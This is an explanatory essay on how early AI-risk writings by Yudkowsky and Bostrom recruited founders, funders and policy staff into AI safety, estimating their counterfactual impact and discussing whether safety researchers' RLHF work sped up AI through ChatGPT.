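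Mann no longer agrees with much of Bostrom's book, though it helped bring him into the field. He told his interviewer that language models understand human values better than he had expected, and that the problem now seems significantly easier to him than it did in 2016. He said Bostrom worried about how to keep a superintelligent machine in a box, whereas the public happily gives today's models access to the internet and to bank accounts.

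The founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020, after working together for years, for reasons that came from what they had seen there. Mann said that Altman used to describe the company as three tribes (safety, research and start-up) that had to keep one another in check, which Mann thought was the wrong way to see it. He and his colleagues felt that safety wasn't the top priority when it mattered. Metz and colleagues report that Amodei also disliked how commercial OpenAI had become after its deal with Microsoft, and that he and others asked the board to remove Altman before they left.

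The early writings also influenced Anthropic through its investors. Tallinn led the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Tallinn had invested early in DeepMind too.

### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn had time to read in 2009 because of a lawsuit. Skype's founders were fighting the private equity firms that had bought much of the company, and he was on the opposite side from Skype, which made it hard for him to do his job there. In an essay for Edge, he explains that he was looking for other important things to do and ended up reading Yudkowsky. He was struck by the argument that powerful AI would not turn out well unless people worked to make it do so. He met Yudkowsky that year and began giving money.

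He chose the cause partly because so few people were working on it. He writes that inequality and global warming were clearly important, but that he couldn't have made a significant difference to them, whereas in AI risk he could help simply by lending his name. He put the arguments into his own words and gave talks to people who would listen to an engineer from Skype more readily than to an unknown blogger. He also introduced organisations to one another so that they would coordinate.

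Tallinn then helped to start two organisations that looked much more respectable than the Singularity Institute had. He founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, which later funded Ramana Kumar's project with a MIRI researcher. Some of the people who met AI risk through a Cambridge seminar or a Future of Life Institute grant therefore owed their introduction indirectly to Yudkowsky's essays.

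Among the funders, Tallinn's case is the strongest evidence that a text can bring someone to the subject. He describes the reading himself, he did it before he knew the people involved, and he began donating within months. But he already had a fortune and was looking for a cause, and most readers are in neither position.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Holden Karnofsky was harder to persuade. In May 2012, a year after he interviewed the Singularity Institute's staff, he published a long critique on LessWrong that advised against giving the institute money. He argued that it worried too much about AI systems that pursue goals on their own, when engineers might instead build "tools" that work like a map program, which shows the driver the best route but doesn't steer the car. He also doubted that the institute's staff had the skills or track record for such an ambitious project.

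Many LessWrong readers welcomed the critique, and MIRI accepted part of it. Nate Soares took questions from forum readers when he replaced Luke Muehlhauser as its director. He said the old organisation had definitely made some obvious mistakes and referred readers to what Karnofsky had written. Karnofsky kept talking to MIRI, and by early 2014 the two sides had published records of four conversations.

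The last of these conversations took place on 16 January 2014. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014) opens with Yudkowsky saying he had never seen Karnofsky discuss existential risk in public at any length, and Muehlhauser saying his last guess about Karnofsky's views had been wrong. Karnofsky replied that he was interested in global catastrophic risks, meaning disasters on a worldwide scale, and thought it was a mistake to care only about those that could end humanity. So he was taking catastrophes seriously by then, but had not yet chosen AI as a priority. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) includes a summary that Karnofsky drafted and the other two edited.

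Three things seem to have changed his view over the next two years. He knew several able people in machine learning, including Amodei, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, who took the problem seriously but didn't agree with MIRI about how to solve it. AI researchers had also begun to discuss safety in public, including at the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. And he had expected experts to have good answers to the worry but gradually found that they didn't. In a 2016 essay on subjects where he had changed his mind, he wrote that no academic field could be considered the home of the relevant expertise.

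Tallinn had applied much the same test when he went around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal. He was satisfied within days, while Karnofsky needed about four years. Both men had met the argument in the early writings, but they were persuaded by finding that knowledgeable people had no convincing reply, something they could not have learned from any text alone.

Karnofsky still disagreed with MIRI's way of working. In the 2013 discussion he had argued that academics could do good safety research if someone got them to work on it, and that it was fairly easy to rally people behind safety. According to MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky disagreed on both points. Open Philanthropy's later grants followed Karnofsky's view. In 2017 it awarded $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI, and the OpenAI grant came with a board seat for Karnofsky.

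The announcement of the OpenAI grant also shows how closely connected these people were. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei. A friend whose judgement he trusted could have influenced him more than any essay. But these friends had also read or argued with the early writers, so it would be very hard to separate the influence of the texts from that of his personal ties.

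### Dustin Moskovitz

Most of the money Karnofsky directed came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former journalist. According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), the couple set up a non-profit called Good Ventures to give away most of their fortune while Karnofsky was running GiveWell. Tuna had read Peter Singer's book on the duty to help people in extreme poverty, and she was looking for charities that could show results. The two organisations began working together, and their partnership became Open Philanthropy.

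Moskovitz and Tuna hired people to find the best causes, and those people later settled on AI. The early writings could therefore affect how the two spent their fortune by persuading one adviser, without persuading either donor. A book about global poverty led the donors to a charity evaluator, which later led them to AI risk. Singer's high ranking in Open Philanthropy's survey would also suggest an indirect route like this. Hao writes that interest in catastrophic AI risk was accelerating when Anthropic began in 2021, mainly because of the growth of effective altruism, which technology billionaires funded.

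### Policy staff

Policy specialists are harder to trace than founders, because few reporters write profiles of them and their official biographies begin with a degree. Five of the best known took quite different routes:

| Person | Before AI policy | How they entered it |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Student in Melbourne, active in effective altruism | GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, then a Georgetown think tank |
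| Miles Brundage | Energy policy, then a doctorate on science and society | Future of Humanity Institute, then OpenAI |
| Allan Dafoe | Political scientist at Yale who studied war and peace | Future of Humanity Institute, then DeepMind |
| Jack Clark | Technology reporter | OpenAI, then Anthropic |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Doctoral student in philosophy | AI forecasting at small non-profits, then OpenAI |

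Toner's career depended on effective altruism at nearly every step. She met the movement through a group in Melbourne, worked for organisations Karnofsky ran, and in 2019 helped start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, which opened with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. She joined OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. Someone in the Melbourne group had presumably read Bostrom or Yudkowsky, but Toner came into the field through a local group, an employer and a grant.

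Brundage clearly knew the texts, since in 2015 he published an academic review of *Superintelligence* that urged readers to take it seriously. He was already studying how societies govern new technology, so the book may have directed that interest toward AI. Kokotajlo contributed regularly to LessWrong before OpenAI hired him in 2022, and of the five he most resembles the readers Muehlhauser had hoped to recruit. Clark had been writing about AI for a living and would have come across the debate over Bostrom's book as news.

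Brundage and Dafoe both worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Toner was affiliated with the centre for AI governance that Dafoe led there. Bostrom may have done as much for AI policy by employing people at the institute as by writing a bestseller. The institute gave a political scientist or an energy specialist a salary, colleagues and a reason to spend years on a subject that hardly any university department recognised. A university probably would not have housed such an institute without the kind of arguments Bostrom published, so his writing deserves some of the credit for those jobs.

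Governments hired from the same circles when they set up AI safety institutes in 2023 and 2024. The American institute made Christiano, who had come from the early online discussions, its head of AI safety. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, became chief scientist of the British institute. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked with Dafoe in Oxford before moving to OpenAI.

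The institutes' leaders had other backgrounds. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, had been a White House economic adviser, and Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British one, was a technology investor. Both governments acted after ChatGPT had made AI an ordinary political issue. They needed technical staff who had already thought about extreme risks, and most of these people worked at a few companies and non-profits where the early writings were well known.

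Newer policy staff can enter the field through fellowships. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy has funded, pays people with technical knowledge to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks in Washington. A fellow might be a biologist or an engineer who wants to try government and has never heard of the Sequences. The programme exists partly because a funder whose staff had spent years arguing with Yudkowsky came to believe in AI risk. The early writings did influence this route, but only slightly and indirectly, so a fellow asked how they came to AI policy would have no reason to mention them.

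## Would they have come anyway, and who was put off?

Ben Mann says he decided to join OpenAI as soon as he had read *Superintelligence*. The book's effect depends on what he would have done without it, which he can't report even if he remembers everything perfectly. He had a friend who knew one of OpenAI's founders and might have heard about AI risk from that friend within a year or two. Anyone who says that a text brought someone into AI safety is also guessing how likely the person was to come anyway, and how much later.

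### Counting the years a text added

Suppose a reader works in AI safety for *L* years. Without the text, there is a probability *p* that the reader would have entered the field anyway, but *s* years later. With probability 1 − *p* the text added the whole career, and with probability *p* it added only the *s* years. The expected gain is

(1 − *p*)*L* + *ps*.

Other people would have done some of this work if the reader had stayed away. If *r* is the share they would have done, the text added

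(1 − *r*) × [(1 − *p*)*L* + *ps*]

years of work to the field. (In the simpler formula given earlier, *r* stood for the fraction of people who would have come anyway. Here that is *p*, and *r* covers only replacement by others.)

Take a career of 20 years, a delay of three years, and half the work replaceable. If *p* is 0.6, the expected gain is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 3 = 9.8 years, and half of that is 4.9. If *p* is 0.9, the gain is 2 + 2.7 = 4.7 years, and half of that is 2.35. These inputs are only illustrations, since nobody has measured any of them. The table shows how the answer changes with other values:

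| Chance of coming anyway | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.3 | 11.92 years | 7.45 years | 2.98 years |
| *p* = 0.6 | 7.84 years | 4.90 years | 1.96 years |
| *p* = 0.9 | 3.76 years | 2.35 years | 0.94 years |

Replaceability (*r*) matters most, but only by a small margin. Raising *r* from 0.2 to 0.8 divides the answer by four, while raising *p* from 0.3 to 0.9 divides it by a little over three. If someone else would have done all of the work (*r* = 1), the text added nothing, even if this reader would certainly have stayed away without it. The delay (*s*) matters mainly when *p* is high. At *p* = 0.9, doubling *s* from three to six years raises the answer from 2.35 to 3.7.

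This is a problem because we can learn less about *r* from researchers' own stories than about any other input. *r* has probably also risen over time. According to Transformer, the training programme MATS now has an acceptance rate nearly as low as Harvard's, so if one fellow hadn't applied, someone almost as good would have taken the place. In 2010, by contrast, the Singularity Institute was urging hesitant readers to apply anyway.

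### When several causes were needed

Ramana Kumar's route into AI safety included the Sequences, a MIRI workshop, a collaborator, a grant and an employer. If all five were necessary, removing any one would have kept him out of the field. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of one whole career, and the five impacts add up to five careers, although he had only one.

When either of two causes would have been enough, the sum of their counterfactual impacts is too low. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. By the same reasoning, neither LessWrong nor GiveWell gets any credit for someone who found them separately and would have gone into AI safety through either.

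Sempere prefers to divide credit by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It supposes that the causes arrive one at a time and gives each cause the average of what it adds on arrival, taken over every possible order. The book adds nothing if it arrives before the friend, because the friend is still missing, and one researcher if it arrives second, so its share is a half, as is the friend's. In the calculus example, whoever comes first adds everything and the other adds nothing, so each gets half. The shares always add up to the total, and causes that play the same part get equal shares.

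Under this rule, the Sequences would get a fifth of the credit for Kumar's career. If half the work in a 20-year career is replaceable, the career is worth ten years, and the Sequences' share would be two years. But the share depends on how one counts the causes. Counting the workshop and the collaborator as a single cause would give the Sequences a quarter. Sempere finds the same problem in an example about vaccination in India, where splitting the government into ten agencies changes everyone's share.

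The rule also helps assign credit when people are replaceable. Suppose three equally qualified people, with nothing else to do, apply for one post that will produce 100 units of good. No applicant has any counterfactual impact, since another would take the job. By Sempere's calculation, the organisation that created the post gets 75 units and each applicant gets 8.33. With only one applicant, the organisation and the applicant get 50 each. An able volunteer therefore deserved a larger share of the credit around 2010, when few people applied, and whoever creates jobs and training places deserves a larger share now.

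Shapley values can mislead someone who still has a choice to make. In another of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can pool their money on a project worth 15 units or each fund a separate project worth 10. Half of 15 is less than 10, so the rule favors the separate projects, which together produce 20 units. But suppose Bob has already paid his share of the joint project. Alice would now add 15 units by completing it and only 10 by funding a separate one, so she should complete it. One can fix the rule by treating Bob's payment as settled before dividing the credit.

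A funder deciding whether to pay for a new book on AI risk is in Alice's position, because most of the other causes are already in place, and should ask what the book would add. People arguing about the Sequences are dividing credit for something that has already happened, and it matters more to them that the shares add up to the total.

### How likely readers were to come anyway

In its 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy asked respondents whether something else would have had a similar effect if an important event in their lives had not happened. Respondents could only guess at what would have happened otherwise.

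The 13 of 217 respondents (6%) who had found two of these communities independently are better evidence, because they had a second way in. Open Philanthropy did not ask about this, so 6% is a minimum. Some of them might not have followed the second route as far as a career.

Asya collected accounts from people who had begun work relevant to AI safety within the previous five years, and she admits she cherry-picked them. Of the nine people whose stories she tells at length, three mention an early text. One is Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, who read HPMOR at 14 and found LessWrong through it. HPMOR may have been necessary for his career, but it was clearly not enough. At university he still expected to go into finance, and after graduating he nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street. He changed course after a call with 80,000 Hours, which put him in touch with people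 doing the work, and a year of internships.

Ryan Kidd, who has co-led MATS since 2022, read HPMOR and LessWrong in high school, but did not expect human-level AI to arrive soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism in about 2020. He ranks HPMOR fourth among his influences, behind his university group, Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* and a workshop in Berkeley. Marius Hobbhahn was handed *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015, and started doing safety research on the side seven years later. When Asya asked him what had mattered most, he named people, grants, MATS and the funders who helped him start Apollo Research (a non-profit that tests AI models for deception), but not the book.

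Two others were worried before they had met anyone in the field. Max Nadeau decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for this to go well, but he didn't know anyone was working on it. Adam Kaufman knew from an early age that a superintelligence would be frightening, but assumed nobody would build one while he was alive. This supports the sceptic's claim that people can develop the fear on their own, though both credit a Harvard student group with leading them to work on the problem.

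People in this later group who guess at a delay tend to guess a short one. Catherine Brewer thought that having friends at Oxford who already took AI safety seriously had saved "like six months or something". Julian Hazell, who makes grants in AI governance, would probably have ended up in that work anyway, but a grant and a fellowship got him there much faster. Both were talking about people and programmes they encountered after 2016, when there were many other ways into the field.

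All these accounts are about one person missing one influence while the rest of the world stays the same. If nobody had written the early texts, some of the other routes would have been missing too, because the Harvard group, MATS and Open Philanthropy's grants all owe something to people who had read or argued with Yudkowsky and Bostrom. So *p* could be 0.9 for each reader considered separately, but much lower for all of them in a world without the texts.

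In a second survey, which Asya's team ran in 2023, 12 of 329 people put Ord's writing among their top four influences, the same number as named Bostrom's. Ord's book *The Precipice* therefore looks like a good replacement for *Superintelligence*, though he had worked for years at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and might not have written the same book without Bostrom.

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge is a better test, because he warned about AI without help from Yudkowsky or Bostrom. In his 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and asked whether humanity could survive it. His essay did not produce a field of research. Yudkowsky's institute turned to safety about ten years later, and Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley only in 2016. This suggests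 that, without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, the field might have started much more than three years later. A sceptic can reply that AI in 1993 was too weak to frighten many people, and that Vinge's readers would have organised themselves once it improved.

### Later routes and the growth of the field

Most people who entered after 2016 had plenty of routes into the field. In the 2023 survey, 25% of respondents put a university group among their top four influences, 20% put 80,000 Hours and 12% put effective altruism conferences. Yudkowsky's writing came next, with 11%. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. Asya's team also found some respondents through the organisations it was asking about, which would favour those organisations over books. She adds that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, whereas newcomers now often encounter AI safety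 directly.

Conversations with outsiders also became easier. In *Lessons learned from talking to greater than 100 academics* (2022), Hobbhahn describes several years of talking about AI safety with students and researchers, most of them doctoral students. By 2022 he could point to the language model GPT-3 and ask what might go wrong with a system that was ten years more advanced and that nobody understood. This was usually enough to convince people that someone should work on the problem. He thought he might have become better at explaining it, but also that AI had improved enough for people to picture the danger themselves.

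The field's headcount grew over the same period. In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people were working on AI safety (quoted by technicalities in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*). According to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, there were about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022, of whom 300 did technical work. By September 2025 there were about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. A curve fitted to the data since 2010 shows technical staff growing by about 21% a year. At that rate, the 620 people on the analysis's detailed list for 2025 would have grown to about 750 by September 2026.

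The same analysis lists technical safety organisations and research groups by the year they began. Counting one duplicate entry only once, the dates fall as follows:

| Founded | Organisations and groups |
|---|---|
| Before 2016 | 5 |
| 2016–2019 | 8 |
| 2020–2022 | 26 |
| 2023–September 2025 | 30 |

The list shows five new groups in 2016, the year DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, and only three in the next three years. If impressive machines were enough to draw people in, there should have been a surge after that match in March 2016. The surge began in 2020 and 2021, at about the time of GPT-3 and well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. This gives the sceptic some support, since language models drew people in after a Go program had failed to. But the early 2020s also brought more money, and people already in the field started many of the new organisations.

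These figures are rough. The list probably misses groups that closed and left little trace, which would make the early years look emptier than they were. Commenters pointed out that it also leaves out research institutes in China and many academics who work on safety outside safety organisations. It may also overcount in places, since a researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that only about a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on risks from very advanced AI.

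The missing academics matter for *r* because they might have done some of the work that recruits did. The writer technicalities argues in a post that researchers in neighbouring areas contribute at least as much to AI safety, to within an order of magnitude, as effective altruists do, and has high confidence that the contribution is notable but low confidence in the particular numbers. Hobbhahn found rich academic literatures on robustness (whether a system keeps working in unfamiliar conditions) and interpretability (what happens inside it), and thought that safety researchers sometimes reinvented existing work. But he noted that this work was often close to what they wanted, not an exact match. Recruits who chose those topics were probably easier to replace than recruits who studied how a capable system might deceive its makers.

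### Why an early year may count for more

The formula counts a year of work in 2008 the same as a year in 2025, although the first people in a field train and hire the next ones. Paul Christiano, an early LessWrong user, founded the Alignment Research Center. METR, which tests what frontier AI models can do, began as one of its projects and now has about 30 staff. John Wentworth mentored Kidd at MATS, which Kidd now helps run. Evan Hubinger mentored Hobbhahn there and encouraged him to start Apollo, which has about 20 staff.

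How much a late start would matter depends on why the field grew. If people enter mainly because someone already there teaches, funds or hires them, the field grows in proportion to its size. At 21% a year, it grows by a factor of 1.21³ ≈ 1.77 in three years, so a field that began three years late would be about 44% smaller at every later date. If people enter mainly because AI has become impressive, a field that began late would catch up as AI improved, and the delay would have little lasting effect.

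The slow growth before 2020 fits the second explanation better, since early entrants had by then been recruiting for more than a decade without many results. But the newcomers of the 2020s needed teachers and employers, and a field with no experienced people could not have absorbed them nearly as fast. Asya, who posts on LessWrong as abergal, says, however, that many people, including some university students, do useful work less than a year after getting involved. If so, a field that started late could have caught up fairly quickly in numbers, though it would still have lacked people with ten years' experience.

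Adding this bonus also makes it easy to count the same work twice. If Christiano gets credit for METR, its other founders and staff can't also get full credit, and the texts that influenced him get only part of his share.

### People who were put off

A text can also put people off the field. Suppose it brings in ten researchers who add 4.9 years of work each, or 49 in all. Suppose it also puts off a hundred people who each had a 5% chance of working in the field for 20 years, and that others would have done half of that work anyway. The loss is 100 × 0.05 × 20 × 0.5 = 50 years, which cancels the gain. If those who would have entered the field still do so, but three years later, the loss is only 7.5 years. Nobody seems to have counted the people whom the early writings put off, or how many of them entered the field later.

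Responses to Open Philanthropy's survey give a hint that some people were put off. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that respondents more often disliked rationalist influences and more often said that these had harmed them. The survey missed anyone the texts had driven away completely, so opinion among everyone who encountered them was presumably worse than the survey shows.

Established researchers had particular reasons to stay away. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics had written off the people worried about existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Krueger has also written that some claims on LessWrong make senior researchers think its users are very confident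 and know very little. These are two people's impressions, but both work in the academic field.

Hobbhahn found something similar in his conversations. He was less likely to be taken seriously when he began with human extinction, and people who ignored a blog post would read a paper. Professors and postdoctoral researchers were the quickest to dismiss the subject, though he had spoken to only a few professors and some of them were intrigued. This suggests that the Sequences, which are blog posts, and any book that begins with extinction may have put some researchers off. But Hobbhahn also found that people who agreed with him rarely changed what they worked on. If few of the researchers who were put off would have changed their work anyway, the field lost less than it seems.

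*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (2022) describes a pilot study in which Vael Gates and a colleague showed introductory pieces to 28 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The participants preferred technical pieces by other machine learning researchers. A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt ranked first, and a long philosophical report by Joe Carlsmith, which many effective altruists admire, ranked last. Participants complained about philosophical approaches and too much emphasis on fear, and asked for more experimental evidence.

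None of the pieces was one of the early writings, although Carlsmith's report is closer in style to *Superintelligence* than to an ordinary technical paper. The study also measured whether participants liked a piece, agreed with it and found it informative, but not whether it changed what they did. Commenters noticed that Steinhardt's posts barely discussed alignment or existential risk. Participants may have liked the posts because they left out the part that was hard to accept. If so, a gentler version of *Superintelligence* would have offended fewer people but also told readers less.

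Many experts may never have encountered the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least worried. They might worry more if they read more, but it is just as possible that people who find the subject silly don't read about it.

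### A narrow field

Critics also argue that the early writings attracted people who were too much alike. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe how researchers who work on AI's present harms tend to make this criticism. These researchers see people concerned with alignment as mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent and secular backgrounds, who think they speak for humanity in general and overlook harms that fall on others. Bristow and colleagues say they are describing a stereotype they don't endorse, and they spend much of the paper on how the two groups overlap. But they think differences in background may partly explain the groups' different priorities.

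The evidence about education is firmer. In Open Philanthropy's survey, the effective altruism groups at just four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) received between 40% and 55% of the credit that respondents gave to such groups. Rose adds that Princeton and MIT had much less influence, so even among famous universities, the chance of being recruited depended on who had started a group there. The critics could reasonably say that this is a narrow way to choose people for a problem that affects everyone, though the funder's choice of respondents may make the field look narrower than it was.

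In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors studied how the field holds together by examining its web forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. They conclude that effective altruists, longtermists and people concerned about existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. The paper opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads books like *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. The student acquires a moral outlook, friends and a research method at roughly the same time.

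If they are right, someone who liked the research but disliked the outlook would have found the field harder to enter. The study doesn't count the people who stayed out, so it can't show how often this happened, but Transformer gives examples of how it could happen. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a small team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew, because he would have to vet a stranger. People who wanted to join the Alignment Forum, where many researchers publish, first had to earn the trust of existing members. The moderators said working on alignment professionally was not enough.

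Defenders of the early writings can reply that the filter was useful. In 2010, people who took up AI risk could expect low pay, no academic credit and some ridicule. Texts that appealed only to people who would follow an argument anyway were likely to find the few who would put up with this, and a small group who knew one another could work quickly without much checking. Hobbhahn's experience gives this reply some support. Many of the doctoral students he met wanted to describe their existing research as AI safety without changing it much, which is understandable when a career depends on publications. A gentler campaign in 2010 might have recruited mostly people like them.

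Besides selecting for courage, the filter favored people who enjoyed very long blog posts and felt at home on LessWrong, though neither trait is necessary for good research. Dario Amodei and Steinhardt rejected much of MIRI's picture of how AI would fail and went on to do influential safety work, so the field could benefit from people who disliked parts of the early writings. Money was also a filter. Hobbhahn wanted to work on AI safety but worried about whether it was financially responsible, until a grant resolved that worry. Others with the same convictions and no grant may have taken ordinary jobs.

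The case for a narrow filter is also weaker now that the problem is no longer unfashionable. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and Saphra says that university departments have plenty of students who want to work on safety. Laws and public pressure, unlike research papers, need many supporters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that the field may achieve its goals only with a broader base.

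## Did the people recruited make AI safer or speed it up?

Several researchers who entered the field to make AI safe, some of them through LessWrong, helped build ChatGPT, which set off the AI boom. Two people who argued in detail about how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of ChatGPT estimated one to four weeks and 8 to 16 weeks, respectively. On safety, outside reviewers agreed in 2026 that one leading company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they credited this mostly to the models' limits rather than to the safety work.

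### From human feedback to ChatGPT

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, makes the fullest case against his own field in *What just happened?* He argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI at the three leading companies that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. He isn't sure that faster progress was bad for the world, but he is confident that nobody should trust people with great power if they tend to produce the opposite of what they intend.

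At OpenAI, the safety work began with the theoretical problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose output is too complicated for them to check. By about 2018 researchers had three proposals. Paul Christiano wanted to combine many AI systems that each imitate a person, Geoffrey Irving wanted two systems to debate in front of a human judge, and Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, wanted AI assistants to help people evaluate other AI systems. All three proposals required a practical way to train AI on human judgements.

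They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two answers from a model. Researchers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model by trial and error until the second gives its answers high scores. Christiano and his colleagues first used the method in 2017, to teach simple behaviours in toy environments. He had considered testing it with computer-generated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing.

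The next step was to apply RLHF to language models, which predict the next word of a text. Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever had done most of the work on GPT-1, the company's first large language model. Amodei pushed to build much bigger versions, GPT-2 and GPT-3, arguing in part that alignment researchers needed a model good enough to discuss human values with. Irving later recalled that his team had struggled to make language models obey instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this inside the company.

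Two projects then led to ChatGPT. InstructGPT applied RLHF to GPT-3 so that it would follow instructions instead of just continuing the text it was given. WebGPT, one of John Schulman's projects, let a model look things up on the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman describing WebGPT as alignment work because a model that could check facts would be more honest. This attracted several safety-minded researchers, including William Saunders, who had read a lot of rationalist writing at university. A team member later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing.

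Ngo relies partly on memory and private conversations, but Christiano's account gives the same order of events up to InstructGPT. It is less clear how far the early writings were responsible for these events. Christiano and Amodei knew the writings well, but Leike came to safety work through academic machine learning, and GPT-1 was not a safety project.

### The same steps at DeepMind and Anthropic

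DeepMind's leading scientists expected general intelligence to come from agents that learn in virtual worlds, so they paid little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2. Shane Legg had founded a secretive group, which some colleagues nicknamed the "danger team", to work directly on artificial general intelligence. For a while it was building Gaia, a huge game world where agents would repeat parts of evolution by hunting and eating one another. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it, which suggests that a safety-minded founder's attempt to speed up AI could also fail.

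Irving changed DeepMind's direction when he arrived from OpenAI. He knew OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He couldn't tell his new colleagues this, but he urged them to catch up. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis had doubted that such an easy method would work, but afterwards said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." The work on Sparrow helped DeepMind develop its later Gemini models.

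Irving is probably the clearest case of one safety researcher speeding up a whole company, because DeepMind already had the money and staff but was using them for something else. However, OpenAI released GPT-3 the same year Gopher began, and DeepMind would have found GPT-3 hard to ignore, so Irving may have saved it months rather than years.

In their first paper, Anthropic's researchers said they wanted to study alignment by training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo objects that such assistants hardly existed then, so the researchers were inventing the thing they proposed to make safe. They later used RLHF, then replaced much of the human feedback with AI feedback. In Ngo's view, the more ambitious oversight methods that RLHF was supposed to prepare for have mostly never arrived. But he credits Anthropic for not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT.

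So alignment researchers at all three companies made language models larger and then added RLHF. Some of them had argued that language models were a safer route than reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Ngo thinks people who feared reinforcement learning would not have pioneered RLHF, and he considers the repeated pattern significant evidence that the argument was insincere.

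The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three cases are closer to one decision that spread than to three separate ones. Irving took the approach from OpenAI to DeepMind, and Amodei's group took it from OpenAI to Anthropic. People can also sincerely believe a convenient argument. But these shared ties make it harder for anyone in the group to say that someone else would have done the work, since that person would most likely have been a former colleague with the same motives.

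Ngo's history also covers people who advanced AI more than people who held back, who leave less of a trace. A count of what recruits contributed to AI capabilities would miss the ideas that some of them withheld. Ngo mentions that MIRI kept its research private by default for fear of speeding up AI. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, commented on *What just happened?* that in early 2023 the group had discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as letting them work through a problem in writing. The group published none of this and continued with theory. It got almost no credit for doing so and had trouble raising money and keeping staff.

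### How much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT

Christiano (2023) defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, less than two months after ChatGPT came out. He writes that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on costly human judgements was impractical, so few cared what might go wrong with it later. He wanted to get the basic method working so that researchers could study its failures and move on to better ones. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

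He mainly argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without RLHF, because OpenAI could have used supervised learning, training the model to imitate good examples of conversation. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could use it through a simple chat window, and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He thought people would have noticed anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

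Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. GPT-3 had been available for more than two years without causing such excitement, and RLHF seemed to him to be the main change. The only other company he knew of with an RLHF programme was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. He also recalled that Christiano had doubted in earlier arguments that RLHF would matter much commercially, because if it did, people more interested in capabilities would already be working on it.

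Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had caused $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka put total investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and then agreed that an increase of 2–5% was probably right. But Christiano thought the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer, while Habryka said eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building general intelligence and worried that Google and Microsoft would now race each other. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks.

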